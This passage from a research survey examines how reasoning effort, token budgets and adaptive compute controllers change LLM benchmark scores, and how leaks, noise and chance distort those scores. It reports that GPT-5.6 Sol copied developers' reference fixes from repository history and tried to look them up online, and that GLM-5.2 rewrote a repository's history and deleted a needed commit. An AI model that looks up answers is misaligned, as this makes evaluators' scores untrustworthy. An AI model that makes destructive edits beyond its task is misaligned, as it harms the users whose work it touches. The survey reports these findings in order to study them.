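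In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) had agents measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts and stores heat. The agent designs up to four heating experiments, fits a supplied simulator to the results, and reports each property as a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. On 38 of the 93 tasks, the simulator leaves out some real physics, such as the effect of a glued joint inside the plate, and the agent has no correct simulator to use instead. In one example, the simulator fitted the data almost perfectly but gave a conductivity 12% too low.

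A range's score is its width plus, if the true value lies outside the range, 40 times the gap between that value and the nearer end. The width and gap are measured on a logarithmic scale, and lower scores are better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025 and a range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66. On the tasks with missing physics, Opus 5.5 averaged 0.77 at its default effort and 0.028 at its best setting. Weston and colleagues report that this improvement took 13 to 31 times more reasoning. Older and open-weight models gained little or nothing from reasoning; Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.39 without it and 1.33 with it.

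On the control tasks, where the simulator was adequate, every model's median score was already 0.010 or better at default effort. More reasoning could therefore improve results on only some of the tasks, and an agent isn't told which.

Both benchmarks use simulated worlds with exact answers, but higher effort also helps on natural questions. On GPQA Diamond, with four attempts per question, Sun and colleagues found that Inkling's accuracy rose from 65.3% at low effort to 87.9% at maximum effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 91.0% to 93.1%.

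### Tasks gained and lost

An average gain can hide tasks that a model solved at low effort but failed at high effort. To find such tasks, Sun and colleagues tested eight models at every effort level they could afford. The models were the three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5 and four open-weight models. Each model attempted the 30 AIME problems ten times and the 198 GPQA questions four times. It attempted 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro only once per level, because agentic runs are expensive.

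A model loses a task if it solves the task at low effort but not at high effort. All eight models lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between their lowest and highest effort levels. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh (extra-high) effort, it gained five tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73. On GPQA, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but at medium it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low.

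The cause of some losses is visible in the run. In a task to sanitise a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it did more checking, but it failed because it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit that the test required.

Chance alone would also produce many losses. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 tasks at either effort level, and always gets the same result on the other 59 of the 89 tasks. One run at each level would then show an average of 7.5 losses and 7.5 gains, even though effort makes no difference. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as Sol's eight and five would occur 58% of the time.

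Sun and colleagues checked their results on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks for which other researchers had published four runs per effort level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Every model still lost at least one task at each step up, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 and lost 12 between high and xhigh. Some of these losses could be due to chance, since a model with a 25% chance of success per run fails all four 32% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that such reversals occur at rates comparable to chance, and they do not claim that higher effort makes any particular task harder. The losses still matter to a user who runs a task once, because a run at higher effort may fail where one at lower effort would have succeeded.

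The gain can also depend on the baseline. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 57.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks at low effort and 75.3% at xhigh, a gain of 18 points. It also solved 75.3% with reasoning turned off, so the gain from that baseline is zero.

### Reference fixes in the repository history

Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from the agent finding existing fixes. Each task asks the agent to fix a real issue in a software project so that the code passes the project's tests. The original test environment included the project's version history, which could contain the developers' own fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of the 44 tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

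In one task, Sol with no reasoning fixed the code from the issue description in 15 calls, for $0.19. At xhigh effort, it did the same work, then searched the history, found the official fix, copied it over its own, and confirmed that the two files were identical. Both runs passed, but the xhigh run took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked network access except to approved package registries. Sol's solve rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models' solve rates at their highest settings fell by 11 to 30 points. The table shows how these changes affected each model's gain from its lowest reasoning level to its highest.

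| Model | Original: lowest | Highest | Corrected: lowest | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6% | 84.1% | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 77.3% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% | 79.5% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% | 93.2% | 54.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% | 84.1% | 54.5% | 72.7% |

Luna's gain shrank from 45 points to 9 and Sol's disappeared, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash kept more than half of theirs. These figures are imprecise because each level was run only once on 44 tasks, which makes each task worth 2.3 points. The scoring also puts high effort at a disadvantage because it counts a correct solution as a failure if the run costs more than $5.

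The leak affects comparisons between effort settings more than comparisons between models at one setting, because higher effort made Sol much more likely to look for the answer. In the corrected environment, Sol tried to find the fix online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, although network restrictions stopped it. If a model can look up the answers to a benchmark, its accuracy can therefore rise with effort even if it gets no better at writing fixes.

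### Effort as a multiplier of cost

Sun and colleagues measured the cost of unneeded effort by looking only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the original SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh.

Longer reasoning accounts for only part of this increase. Sol also made more calls, 28.4 on average instead of 14.7, and an agent rereads the growing record of its work at each call. The rise in input charges, from $0.17 to $0.60, made up 44% of the total increase. Turning reasoning off can also be expensive because it can lead to more calls. On the agentic tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it made 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

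Sun and colleagues compare effort to a fixed multiplier on computation, rather than a budget that the model uses only when needed. But the multiplier varies between benchmarks. At xhigh effort, Sol used 2.5 times as much computation as at low effort on Terminal-Bench and 4.5 times as much on SWE-Bench Pro. Tasks that a model always solves also cannot show whether its computation rises faster on harder tasks, as it should, though they do show that the model fails to save computation on easy tasks at high effort.

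Higher effort can thus raise average accuracy even when the model allocates the extra computation badly. Suppose a model is given 100 tasks, and each attempt uses 1 unit of computation at low effort and 4 at high effort. It solves 60 tasks at either level, 15 only at high effort, and 25 at neither. Using high effort for every task raises the number solved from 60 to 75 and the computation from 100 units to 400, but 255 of the 300 extra units go to tasks where the result doesn't change. A perfect controller would use high effort only for the 15 tasks that need it, solving the same 75 with 145 units. Choosing 15 tasks at random for high effort would also use 145 units but solve only about 62.

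Argo-Bench and SciResearch-Eval measure the first kind of gain, from 60 to 75. Measuring the second kind requires comparing the controller with random allocation under the same budget.

### Choosing a level before or after a failure

Sun and colleagues made this comparison for controllers that choose before the work starts. They showed each model the task and asked it to pick the lowest effort level it believed would be enough. The models' choices were not consistently better than random allocation. This result applies only to models that were given a single prompt and not trained to choose effort levels, but it agrees with the weak difficulty ratings that Bae obtained from Gemini and Claude.

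Raising effort only after a failure gave better results. Sun and colleagues call this naïve laddering: the model first tries a task at its lowest effort, then starts again at its highest if an external check rejects the result. Costs include both attempts. On Terminal-Bench, laddering raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% at xhigh to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. All eight models solved more tasks this way, but the cost rose for four of them, including an 88% increase for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

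The improvement in success is weak evidence by itself. Sun and colleagues calculated laddering's results from existing runs and counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort run had solved it, so laddering could never solve fewer tasks than high effort alone. Laddering also requires a reliable way to check whether a task has been solved. A programmer with a good set of tests has one, but on AIME and GPQA the check is the answer key.

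Sun and colleagues made a fairer comparison with the DeepSWE runs by giving every strategy a second attempt after a failure. The table shows success rates, with the average cost per task in brackets. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the success rate at the same average cost as laddering if a random share of tasks got two high-effort attempts and the rest got two low-effort attempts.

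| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high | Random mix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) | 54.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) | 57.4% |

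Two high-effort attempts solved the most tasks with every model. For the GPT-5.6 models and Sonnet 5, laddering beat the random mix by 5 to 7 points, so it directs high effort to tasks that benefit from it. GLM-5.2 gained almost nothing from laddering. Its lowest reasoning level is already "high", so a first attempt at that level saves little.

Laddering can also shorten the wait, since it avoids long runs on tasks that low effort solves. Sun and colleagues valued waiting time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. Including this cost raised the saving for GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench from 4.8% to 19.5%, because waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost. This calculation assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works.

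### Raising the token limit

A token limit caps the computation a run can use, whatever the effort level. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of raising this limit far above the usual values. The team, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run on five benchmarks. They kept effort high throughout and had each model summarise its earlier work whenever the record grew too long. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended early if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

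Each model was run ten times on each task. In five runs it received feedback on whether each submission was correct, and in the other five it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. The table combines both conditions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert-level questions from many fields, and HealthBench tests medical advice. The last column, calculated from the others, divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget so that the gains can be compared.

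| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small only because the token limit was raised so little. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten models in a related set of 71 cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro gave mixed results. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earliest, and the average gain was about one and a half of the 12 problems sampled. A low score at the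 usual limit may therefore be a false null on some benchmarks, while on others raising the limit would change almost nothing.

McFadyen and colleagues count a run as successful once it produces a correct submission, even if the model later replaces it, so the scores cannot fall as the budget grows. In the runs without feedback, this means choosing the correct submission in hindsight. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

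Feedback helped most on HLE. The success rate rose by 25.2 points from the first submission to the best one when the model was told whether it was right, and by 9.3 points without that feedback. Models usually needed 12 or 13 submissions to get most of the gain with feedback, so some of it may come from ruling out guesses. On SWE-Bench Pro, the success rate rose by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on success on the other three benchmarks.

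The token limit was rarely why scores levelled off. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92–100% of the unsolved runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. Starting over helped on some benchmarks. Splitting the full budget among ten independent runs, and counting a task as solved if any run solved it, raised the HLE score from 41.7% to 60.6%. The FrontierMath score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse there with ten short runs than with one long one.

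McFadyen and colleagues gave every task in a benchmark the same limit, so they did not test adaptive allocation. But their results suggest that it could help someone with a mixed workload. Moving tokens from medical questions to mathematics problems would reduce accuracy on the medical questions very little and could add several points on the mathematics problems.

### Several questions under one budget

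A model answering several questions within a fixed token limit must itself divide the tokens among them. Fan and colleagues tested this with exams built from Omni-MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. They made 50 exams with 5 questions, 50 with 10 and 50 with 20. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, as well as DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They varied the order and point values of the same questions to separate the effects of position, difficulty and value.

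They measured effort by splitting the reasoning at each question label the model wrote, such as "Q3:", and counting the tokens up to the next label. The table shows the average correlation between the effort on a question and each of its properties. The first two rows come from exams with equal point values and the third from exams with random ones.

| Property of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
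|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

Models tended to work through the questions in the order given, and later questions received less effort (the average correlation between position and effort was −0.34). Point values made almost no difference. As exams grew from 5 to 20 questions, the share of questions that the open models seriously attempted fell from 80% to 40%. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on about 4.5 questions whether the exam had 10 or 20.

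The token limit partly explains the correlation with position. A model that works in order and runs out of tokens leaves the last questions blank, which is a mistake only if those questions would have earned more points per token than the ones it attempted. Fan and colleagues also gave four models exams on predicting the output of short programs, with 3,000 tokens for 10 or 20 questions. A typical question took about 1,000 tokens, so only about three would fit. If all questions take about the same number of tokens and carry equal points, answering the first three is as good as answering any other three.

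A stricter test is whether models chose the questions that offered the most points per token. Fan and colleagues had the model attempt each question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They scored each question by dividing its point value by the tokens used, or gave it zero if the model failed. They then compared the questions that the model attempted in the exam with the same number of questions with the highest scores. On 10-question exams with random point values, the overlap was 59%, exactly what random choice would produce. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the model had failed when it attempted them separately, though one failed attempt does not prove that a question is beyond the model.

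Asking models to plan their token use had a limited effect. On 20-question exams, it raised the share of questions that the open models attempted from 40% to 54%, but they still worked through the questions in exam order. They spread their tokens more evenly without favouring the questions worth more points, and the correlation between effort and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

The harm from working in order is clearest when the hardest questions come first and carry the fewest points, because a good plan would leave them until last. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro mostly kept to the printed order and scored 16 to 19 points lower with this order than when the easy, valuable questions came first. Most of the weaker open models lost little or nothing. Qwen3-32B tended to start with the later questions and scored slightly higher than it did with the easy questions first.

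Fan and colleagues also compared the shared budget with an equal split, in which the model answered each question separately with its own share of the tokens. With 5 questions, the models scored 2.6 points higher on average under the shared budget. With 10, the two methods were about even, and with 20, every model did worse under the shared budget, by 5.0 points on average. Poor allocation may not explain all of that loss, because the shared budget also put all 20 problems in one prompt.

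## Why gains shrink on natural tasks

The same change to a model can help much more on generated problems than on natural ones. *RecurTrace* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turned Qwen3-1.7B, a small pretrained language model, into a looped one by running three of its middle layers several times, then added a memory that lets each loop read what earlier loops computed. On generated problems with more steps than any in training, the memory raised accuracy from 33.1% to 49.8% in arithmetic and from 38.5% to 56.2% in tracking six changing values. Accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 54.7% on MathQA, a set of math word problems, and from 64.0% to 66.4% on eight standard benchmarks.

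However, the memory did not help on every generated task. When the model had to follow a chain of links from one symbol to the next, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 84.6%. Each step depends only on the current symbol, so older results are useless. A method can't help on a task that doesn't need what it supplies, and many natural tasks don't need it. When a task does need it, the controller may misjudge which questions would benefit, or the scoring may hide the improvement.

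### Little room for improvement

A controller can save only the tokens that a model wastes. It can raise accuracy only where more or less computation changes the answer, as the gain formula above implies.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a perfect stopping rule could save on four benchmarks. It cuts each correct response at the earliest point where the paper's scoring program could have read the answer from the model's output, and keeps wrong responses at full length. The table shows the factor by which this increased the number of correct answers per token.

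| Benchmark | Questions | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CogniLoad | Generated | 1.298 | 2.694 |
| GSM8K | Written by people | 1.004 | 1.618 |
| ProofWriter | Generated | 1.004 | 1.309 |
| ZebraLogic | Generated | 1.000 | 1.045 |

A CogniLoad puzzle describes several people and then lists 20 to 250 statements that change them, such as one that makes everyone in green socks listen to pop music. The model must then answer a question about one person's final state. In ZebraLogic, the model solves grid puzzles from a list of clues. The median reduction in tokens is 23% on CogniLoad and less than 1% on the other three benchmarks. Since two of those three are also generated, the results do not show a clean contrast between synthetic and natural tasks.

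The possible saving also depends on how often the model is right. If correct answers take up a share $c$ of all tokens, and a share $w$ of those tokens comes after the answer first appears, the gain is

$$\frac{1}{1-cw}.$$

With $w=0.5$, the gain is 1.67 for a model that uses 80% of its tokens on correct answers and 1.11 for one that uses 20%. On CogniLoad, wrong answers were on average 23% longer than correct ones, and GPT-5's were 86% longer. This oracle does not shorten wrong answers, but a controller that detected hopeless attempts could save some of their tokens.

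The estimate depends on when the model writes its answer, but a model may be able to answer long before that, as DeepSeek-R1 could when Fu and colleagues interrupted it. A ZebraLogic answer also fills a whole grid, so the scoring program probably cannot read it until the end, even if the model worked it out earlier. A gain of 1.00 therefore doesn't rule out savings from asking the model for its answer earlier.

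On CogniLoad, the error may be in the opposite direction. In the median case, the correct answer first appeared with 92% of the text still to come, which is surprisingly early for a puzzle whose last statement can change the answer. The answer is often a single item, such as a food or a colour, so the program may have counted some coincidental mentions as the answer.

Kaiser and colleagues also give a way to see whether stopping early is the right remedy. They split the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens into three parts:

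$$E_0=1000\cdot\frac{r_{\text{ctx}}\,r_{\text{logic}}}{\mathbb{E}[T]},$$

where $r_{\text{ctx}}$ is the share of questions the model finishes within its token limit, $r_{\text{logic}}$ is its accuracy on those questions, and $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is the average length. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished only 77% of the CogniLoad puzzles but got 97% of those right, so avoiding endless reasoning could help it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs finished every puzzle and got 58% right. Stopping it sooner would save tokens but fix few of its errors. Many of the inefficient models had this second problem.

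### Missing knowledge

More reasoning can help a model combine facts it knows, but it cannot supply a date or a drug interaction that the model never learned. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the prompting made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

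That study tested prompting before models trained to reason were common, and newer results only partly fit the pattern. In McFadyen and colleagues' test, a higher token limit barely helped on medical questions. But higher effort greatly improved Inkling's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, whose questions require specialist knowledge. Many of those questions also require a calculation or a chain of deductions, and a model can sometimes confirm a partly recalled fact by ruling out the alternatives.

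A model that misreads a picture may have a similar problem, since it can reason at length from a wrong observation. In *Learning Adaptive Deliberation Control for Reliable Recognition with Multi-Agent Language Models*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model propose, criticise and revise answers to questions about pictures. Accuracy was 15.9 points higher than with direct answering on mathematics questions, but 9.5 points lower on questions about a picture's overall content. Each category had only about 40 questions, so the drop is about four questions.

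To find out whether missing knowledge is the obstacle, an experimenter can add the relevant fact to the prompt and repeat the test at low and high compute budgets. Suppose more computation raises accuracy from 40% to 41% without the fact, and from 60% to 75% with it. Missing knowledge was then limiting the gain from extra computation. If accuracy stays flat even with the fact, something else is the obstacle.

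### Difficulty that the controller cannot detect

In many generated tasks, the size of the problem shows how much work it needs, and a network can learn to respond to it. Natural questions lack this clue. In the test by Zhai and colleagues, giving more samples to longer questions worked slightly worse than allocating them at random.

A controller also needs to detect the right kind of difficulty. The halting classifier in *RecurTrace* reads the model's hidden states after each loop and estimates whether further loops would help. During training, the label for loop $t$ is "continue" if

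$$\min_{t'>t}\mathcal{L}_{t'}<\mathcal{L}_t-\delta,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the model's loss on the correct answer after $t$ loops and $\delta$ is a small margin. The classifier therefore learns to recognise questions that more computation can improve. Another version learned to recognise questions that the model currently gets wrong.

The test used 2,400 MathQA questions, with at least two loops for each. The table gives averages over three training runs.

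| Method | Accuracy | Average loops |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two loops for every question | 54.7% | 2.00 |
| Classifier trained to detect wrong answers | 55.7% | 2.12 |
| Classifier trained to detect useful loops | 56.9% | 2.04 |
| Oracle | 61.0% | – |

Wrong answers are a poor guide to where a different depth would help, because most stay wrong. Of the questions the model missed with two loops, it answered only 13.9% correctly at even one depth from 1 to 16. Some of those correct answers may have been luck, since the oracle had 16 chances at each question.

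The better classifier recognised a few clear cases where more loops would help, but was close to guessing on the others. It stopped at two loops on 97.3% of the questions and continued on about 65, of which 56 changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. By the loss criterion, more loops would have helped on about 153 questions, and the classifier found 55 of them. On held-out questions, it scored a question that would benefit above one that would not 74% of the time (guessing would give 50%). If the same rate holds for the test questions, it scored the 98 it missed above questions that would not benefit only about 60% of the time.

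Giving hard questions more computation does not guarantee better results. With a lower threshold and no two-loop minimum, questions that the model got wrong after one loop received an average of 0.59 more loops than the others, compared with 0.06 more in the main test. Yet accuracy was only 53.6%, lower than when every question got two loops, even though the average had risen to 2.8 loops. Graves's networks likewise used extra computation at sensible places in Wikipedia text but did not predict the text much better.

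Two measurements can show that a signal is uninformative. The first is how well the signal ranks questions by how much extra computation improves their answers, which is different from how well it predicts errors. The second compares the controller with random allocation, which an experimenter can produce by shuffling the controller's budgets among the questions.

### Thresholds that fit only one setting

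A useful signal can still fail if the threshold is wrong for the new task or model. At a confidence of 0.95, one model might be right 95% of the time and another 75%. DEER's default settings, for example, reduce accuracy far more for some models than for others.

A small change in the rule can also matter on a single benchmark. On MathQA, RecurTrace averaged 2.04 loops at its main threshold of 0.5 with the two-loop minimum, but 1.06 without it. At a threshold of 0.1, the questions the model had missed after one loop averaged 2.01 loops in one set of 300 questions and 4.40 in another. Random draws from one benchmark should rarely differ that much, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The main setting was steadier. When the researchers chose the threshold on seven of the eight sets and tested it on the eighth, the average gain was 2.0 points.

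An experimenter can tell whether the threshold or the signal has failed on the new task by testing the controller twice, once with the old threshold and once with a threshold refitted on a few hundred development questions. If refitting restores the gain, the signal still works. Retraining the signal as well would hide which part had failed.

### Familiarity with the task

A model may do badly on a benchmark because it hasn't learned the format or the kind of answer required. Training on similar questions fixes this, and the improvement can look like better reasoning, but the improvement disappears on a task with an unfamiliar format.

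Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove this advantage by training every model on the test before scoring it. Their procedure has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. It practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It answers each question several times, and training rewards the most common answer.

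They applied this procedure to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In published results, the trained versions scored an average of 27 points above the base model. The procedure nearly eliminated this gap, except for models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which kept their lead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported gain came from familiarity. But the procedure is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so besides teaching the format, it may have given the base model some of the skill that the other models had learned earlier. To rule out memorisation, Wang and Heckel trained models on one half of MATH-500 and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half, but this check cannot distinguish learning the format from learning to reason.

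The study compares trained models rather than adaptive methods, but a trained controller can also look better just because it is familiar with the task, if its baseline has had no training on that task. RecurTrace's main comparison avoids this by fine-tuning the baseline on the same data for the same number of steps. With two loops for every question, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained 0.8 points on 14 tasks that its training data covered and 1.9 points on the eight standard benchmarks. If the gain came only from familiarity, it should have been larger on the covered tasks. However, the model gained only 0.3 and 0.4 points on two further groups of held-out tasks.

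### Noisy labels and graders

Programs can score generated tasks exactly, but the answer keys for natural tasks contain mistakes, and some questions have several defensible answers. Suppose a grader rejects a share $a$ of correct answers and accepts a share $b$ of wrong ones. A model with true accuracy $A$ then scores $(1-a)A+b(1-A)$, so a true improvement of $\Delta$ appears as

$$(1-a-b)\,\Delta.$$

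Lucky guesses have the same effect. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses when it cannot work out the answer is right 25% of the time, so $b=0.25$. If 5% of the keys are also wrong, a 4-point improvement appears as 2.8 points, and detecting it takes about twice as many questions. Stricter scoring can reduce this effect. On MMBench, another set of questions about pictures, Liu and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in every order they tested. With four orders, a model that guessed independently each time would pass about one question in 256.

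Noise can also make the controller allocate computation poorly. Answers to an ambiguous question tend to disagree, and a halting signal can treat that disagreement as difficulty, so the controller uses more computation on a question with no single right answer. Wrong answer keys in the development data can also shift the threshold.

If scoring error rates are the same for both methods, noise makes a gain smaller but cannot reverse it. If the rates differ, noise can distort the result in either direction, as when leaked fixes in SWE-Bench Pro inflated the benefit of high effort. Checking every answer by hand is rarely practical, but only questions on which the two methods differ affect the comparison. RecurTrace's MathQA test had 59 such questions per training run. If the answer key were wrong on five of the 56 apparent improvements, and the earlier answers had been right, the net gain would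 fall from 53 questions to 43.

### A skill that transfers from generated logic

Training on generated problems can still improve a model's answers to natural questions. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, in non-reasoning mode, on generated logic problems. Each problem gives facts and rules about invented properties, along with four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows. The generator builds a proof of each candidate, then breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering one fact or rule, so the model has to search for proofs to tell the candidates apart.

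The simplest version uses only "if A, then B" rules. Richer versions add "and", "not", "or" and finally "for all". The researchers tested the trained models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning, where the original model averaged 49.4%.

| Comparison | Gain with the simplest logic | Gain with the richest logic |
|---|---:|---:|
| About 100 training steps | 2.32 points | 6.33 points |
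| Similar proof depth | 0.49 points | 8.10 points |

The comparison at similar depth does not keep training time equal, so the first row is better evidence that the type of logic matters. The best run used the richest logic for 414 steps and gained 10.66 points.

Familiarity with a format probably does not explain the whole gain, because Wang and colleagues report that neither imitating sample outputs nor reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to correctness reproduced it. But training also led the models to write long chains of thought, and the comparison equalises training steps but not the number of tokens the models use when answering. Part of the gain may therefore come from more test-time compute.

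Even on the generated problems, accuracy fell to chance when proofs were about three times as deep as those in training. The training needed to reach 90% accuracy grew with proof depth $D$ as $D^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ rising from 1.05 for the simplest logic to 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as much training for the simplest logic and about six times as much for the richest.

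In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on generated grid puzzles in the style of ARC. Accuracy was sometimes high on new puzzles from the same generators, but it fell sharply when the grids changed size, even though the rule stayed the same.

### Moving a controller to new tasks and models

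A skill can help on any new problem that calls for it. A stopping rule also needs its signal to mean the same thing on the new problem, so a skill's transfer is weak evidence that the rule will transfer.

RecurTrace's halting method worked on five more benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues trained a new classifier and chose a new threshold for each. The table compares the method with the best of five fixed depths.

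| Benchmark | Best fixed depth | Adaptive | Average loops |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 9.2% | 10.4% | 1.72 |
| MATH | 19.1% | 21.5% | 1.88 |
| AQUA-RAT | 43.3% | 44.1% | 1.14 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9% | 69.7% | 1.06 |
| HotpotQA | 38.1% | 39.6% | 2.76 |

The gains are consistent but small, and the one on AQUA-RAT amounts to two questions out of 254. Scores on GSM8K and MATH are low because the model answers without writing out its reasoning. The table includes no classifier shared between benchmarks, so it shows that the training recipe transfers between them but not whether a trained stopping rule does.

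In a harder test, Liu and colleagues applied a trained controller to new models and tasks. Their system, ADMA, runs four copies of a model as a proposer, a challenger, an arbiter and a coordinator. The controller reads a summary of the discussion, including the level of agreement and recent changes in quality, and adjusts 17 settings, such as how harshly the challenger criticises. They trained it with a Gemini model on legal (LawQA) and financial (FinQA) questions, then used it unchanged with two versions of Qwen on those tasks and on two sets of questions about pictures.

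| Model and task | Direct answer | Fixed settings | Adaptive controller |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5, LawQA | 59.0% | 70.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.5, FinQA | 57.0% | 67.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3.5, MMBench | 65.6% | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.5, MMStar | 47.4% | 50.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.6, LawQA | 77.2% | – | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.6, FinQA | 57.4% | – | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.6, MMBench | 74.0% | – | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.6, MMStar | 49.4% | – | 58.8% |

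Most of the improvement with Qwen3.5 came from the discussion itself, which also occurs with fixed settings. The adaptive controller added about 3 points, but it had to run at least two rounds, while the fixed version could stop after one. On LawQA, Liu and colleagues' figures imply that the fixed version used about 9,200 more tokens per question than a direct answer, and the adaptive version about 16,100 more. Some of the 3 points may therefore come from the extra computation. On MMStar, the adaptive version used only about 1,000 more tokens per question than the fixed one, but the 95% interval for its gain runs from −1.4 to +7.0 points.

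The controller also barely varied the amount of computation on the text tasks. With Qwen3.5, more than 98% of LawQA and FinQA discussions ended after the required two rounds. The procedure for running a discussion was the main thing that transferred, and it used 14 to 19 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

With Qwen3.6, the controller lost 2.4 points on LawQA, a task it had trained on. The interval includes zero, so the loss may be chance. Qwen3.6 was already 18 points better than Qwen3.5 at answering LawQA questions directly, which left fewer errors to correct. On FinQA, where the two models were about equal to start with, the controller gained roughly 14 points with both. Liu and colleagues did not test fixed settings with Qwen3.6, so adaptation may not have contributed to the gains with that model.

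### Causes, symptoms and tests

Several of these causes can affect the same benchmark, and an overall accuracy score does not show which ones are present. For each cause, the table lists a result that suggests it and a test that would help confirm it.

| Cause | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Little headroom | An oracle barely beats the best fixed budget | Interrupt the model at several points, and score the oracle on separate samples |
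| Missing knowledge | Accuracy stays flat as the budget grows | Add the relevant fact to the prompt at a low and a high budget |
| Undetected difficulty | The oracle gains much more than the controller | Shuffle the controller's budgets among the questions |
| Unsuitable threshold | Accuracy or average compute shifts sharply on a new task or model | Refit the threshold and leave the signal unchanged |
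| Task familiarity | The gain is large only on tasks like those in training | Give the baseline the same training before comparing |
| Noisy scoring | The gain changes when the options change order or a person regrades the answers | Regrade the questions on which the two methods differ |

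## How to read a null result

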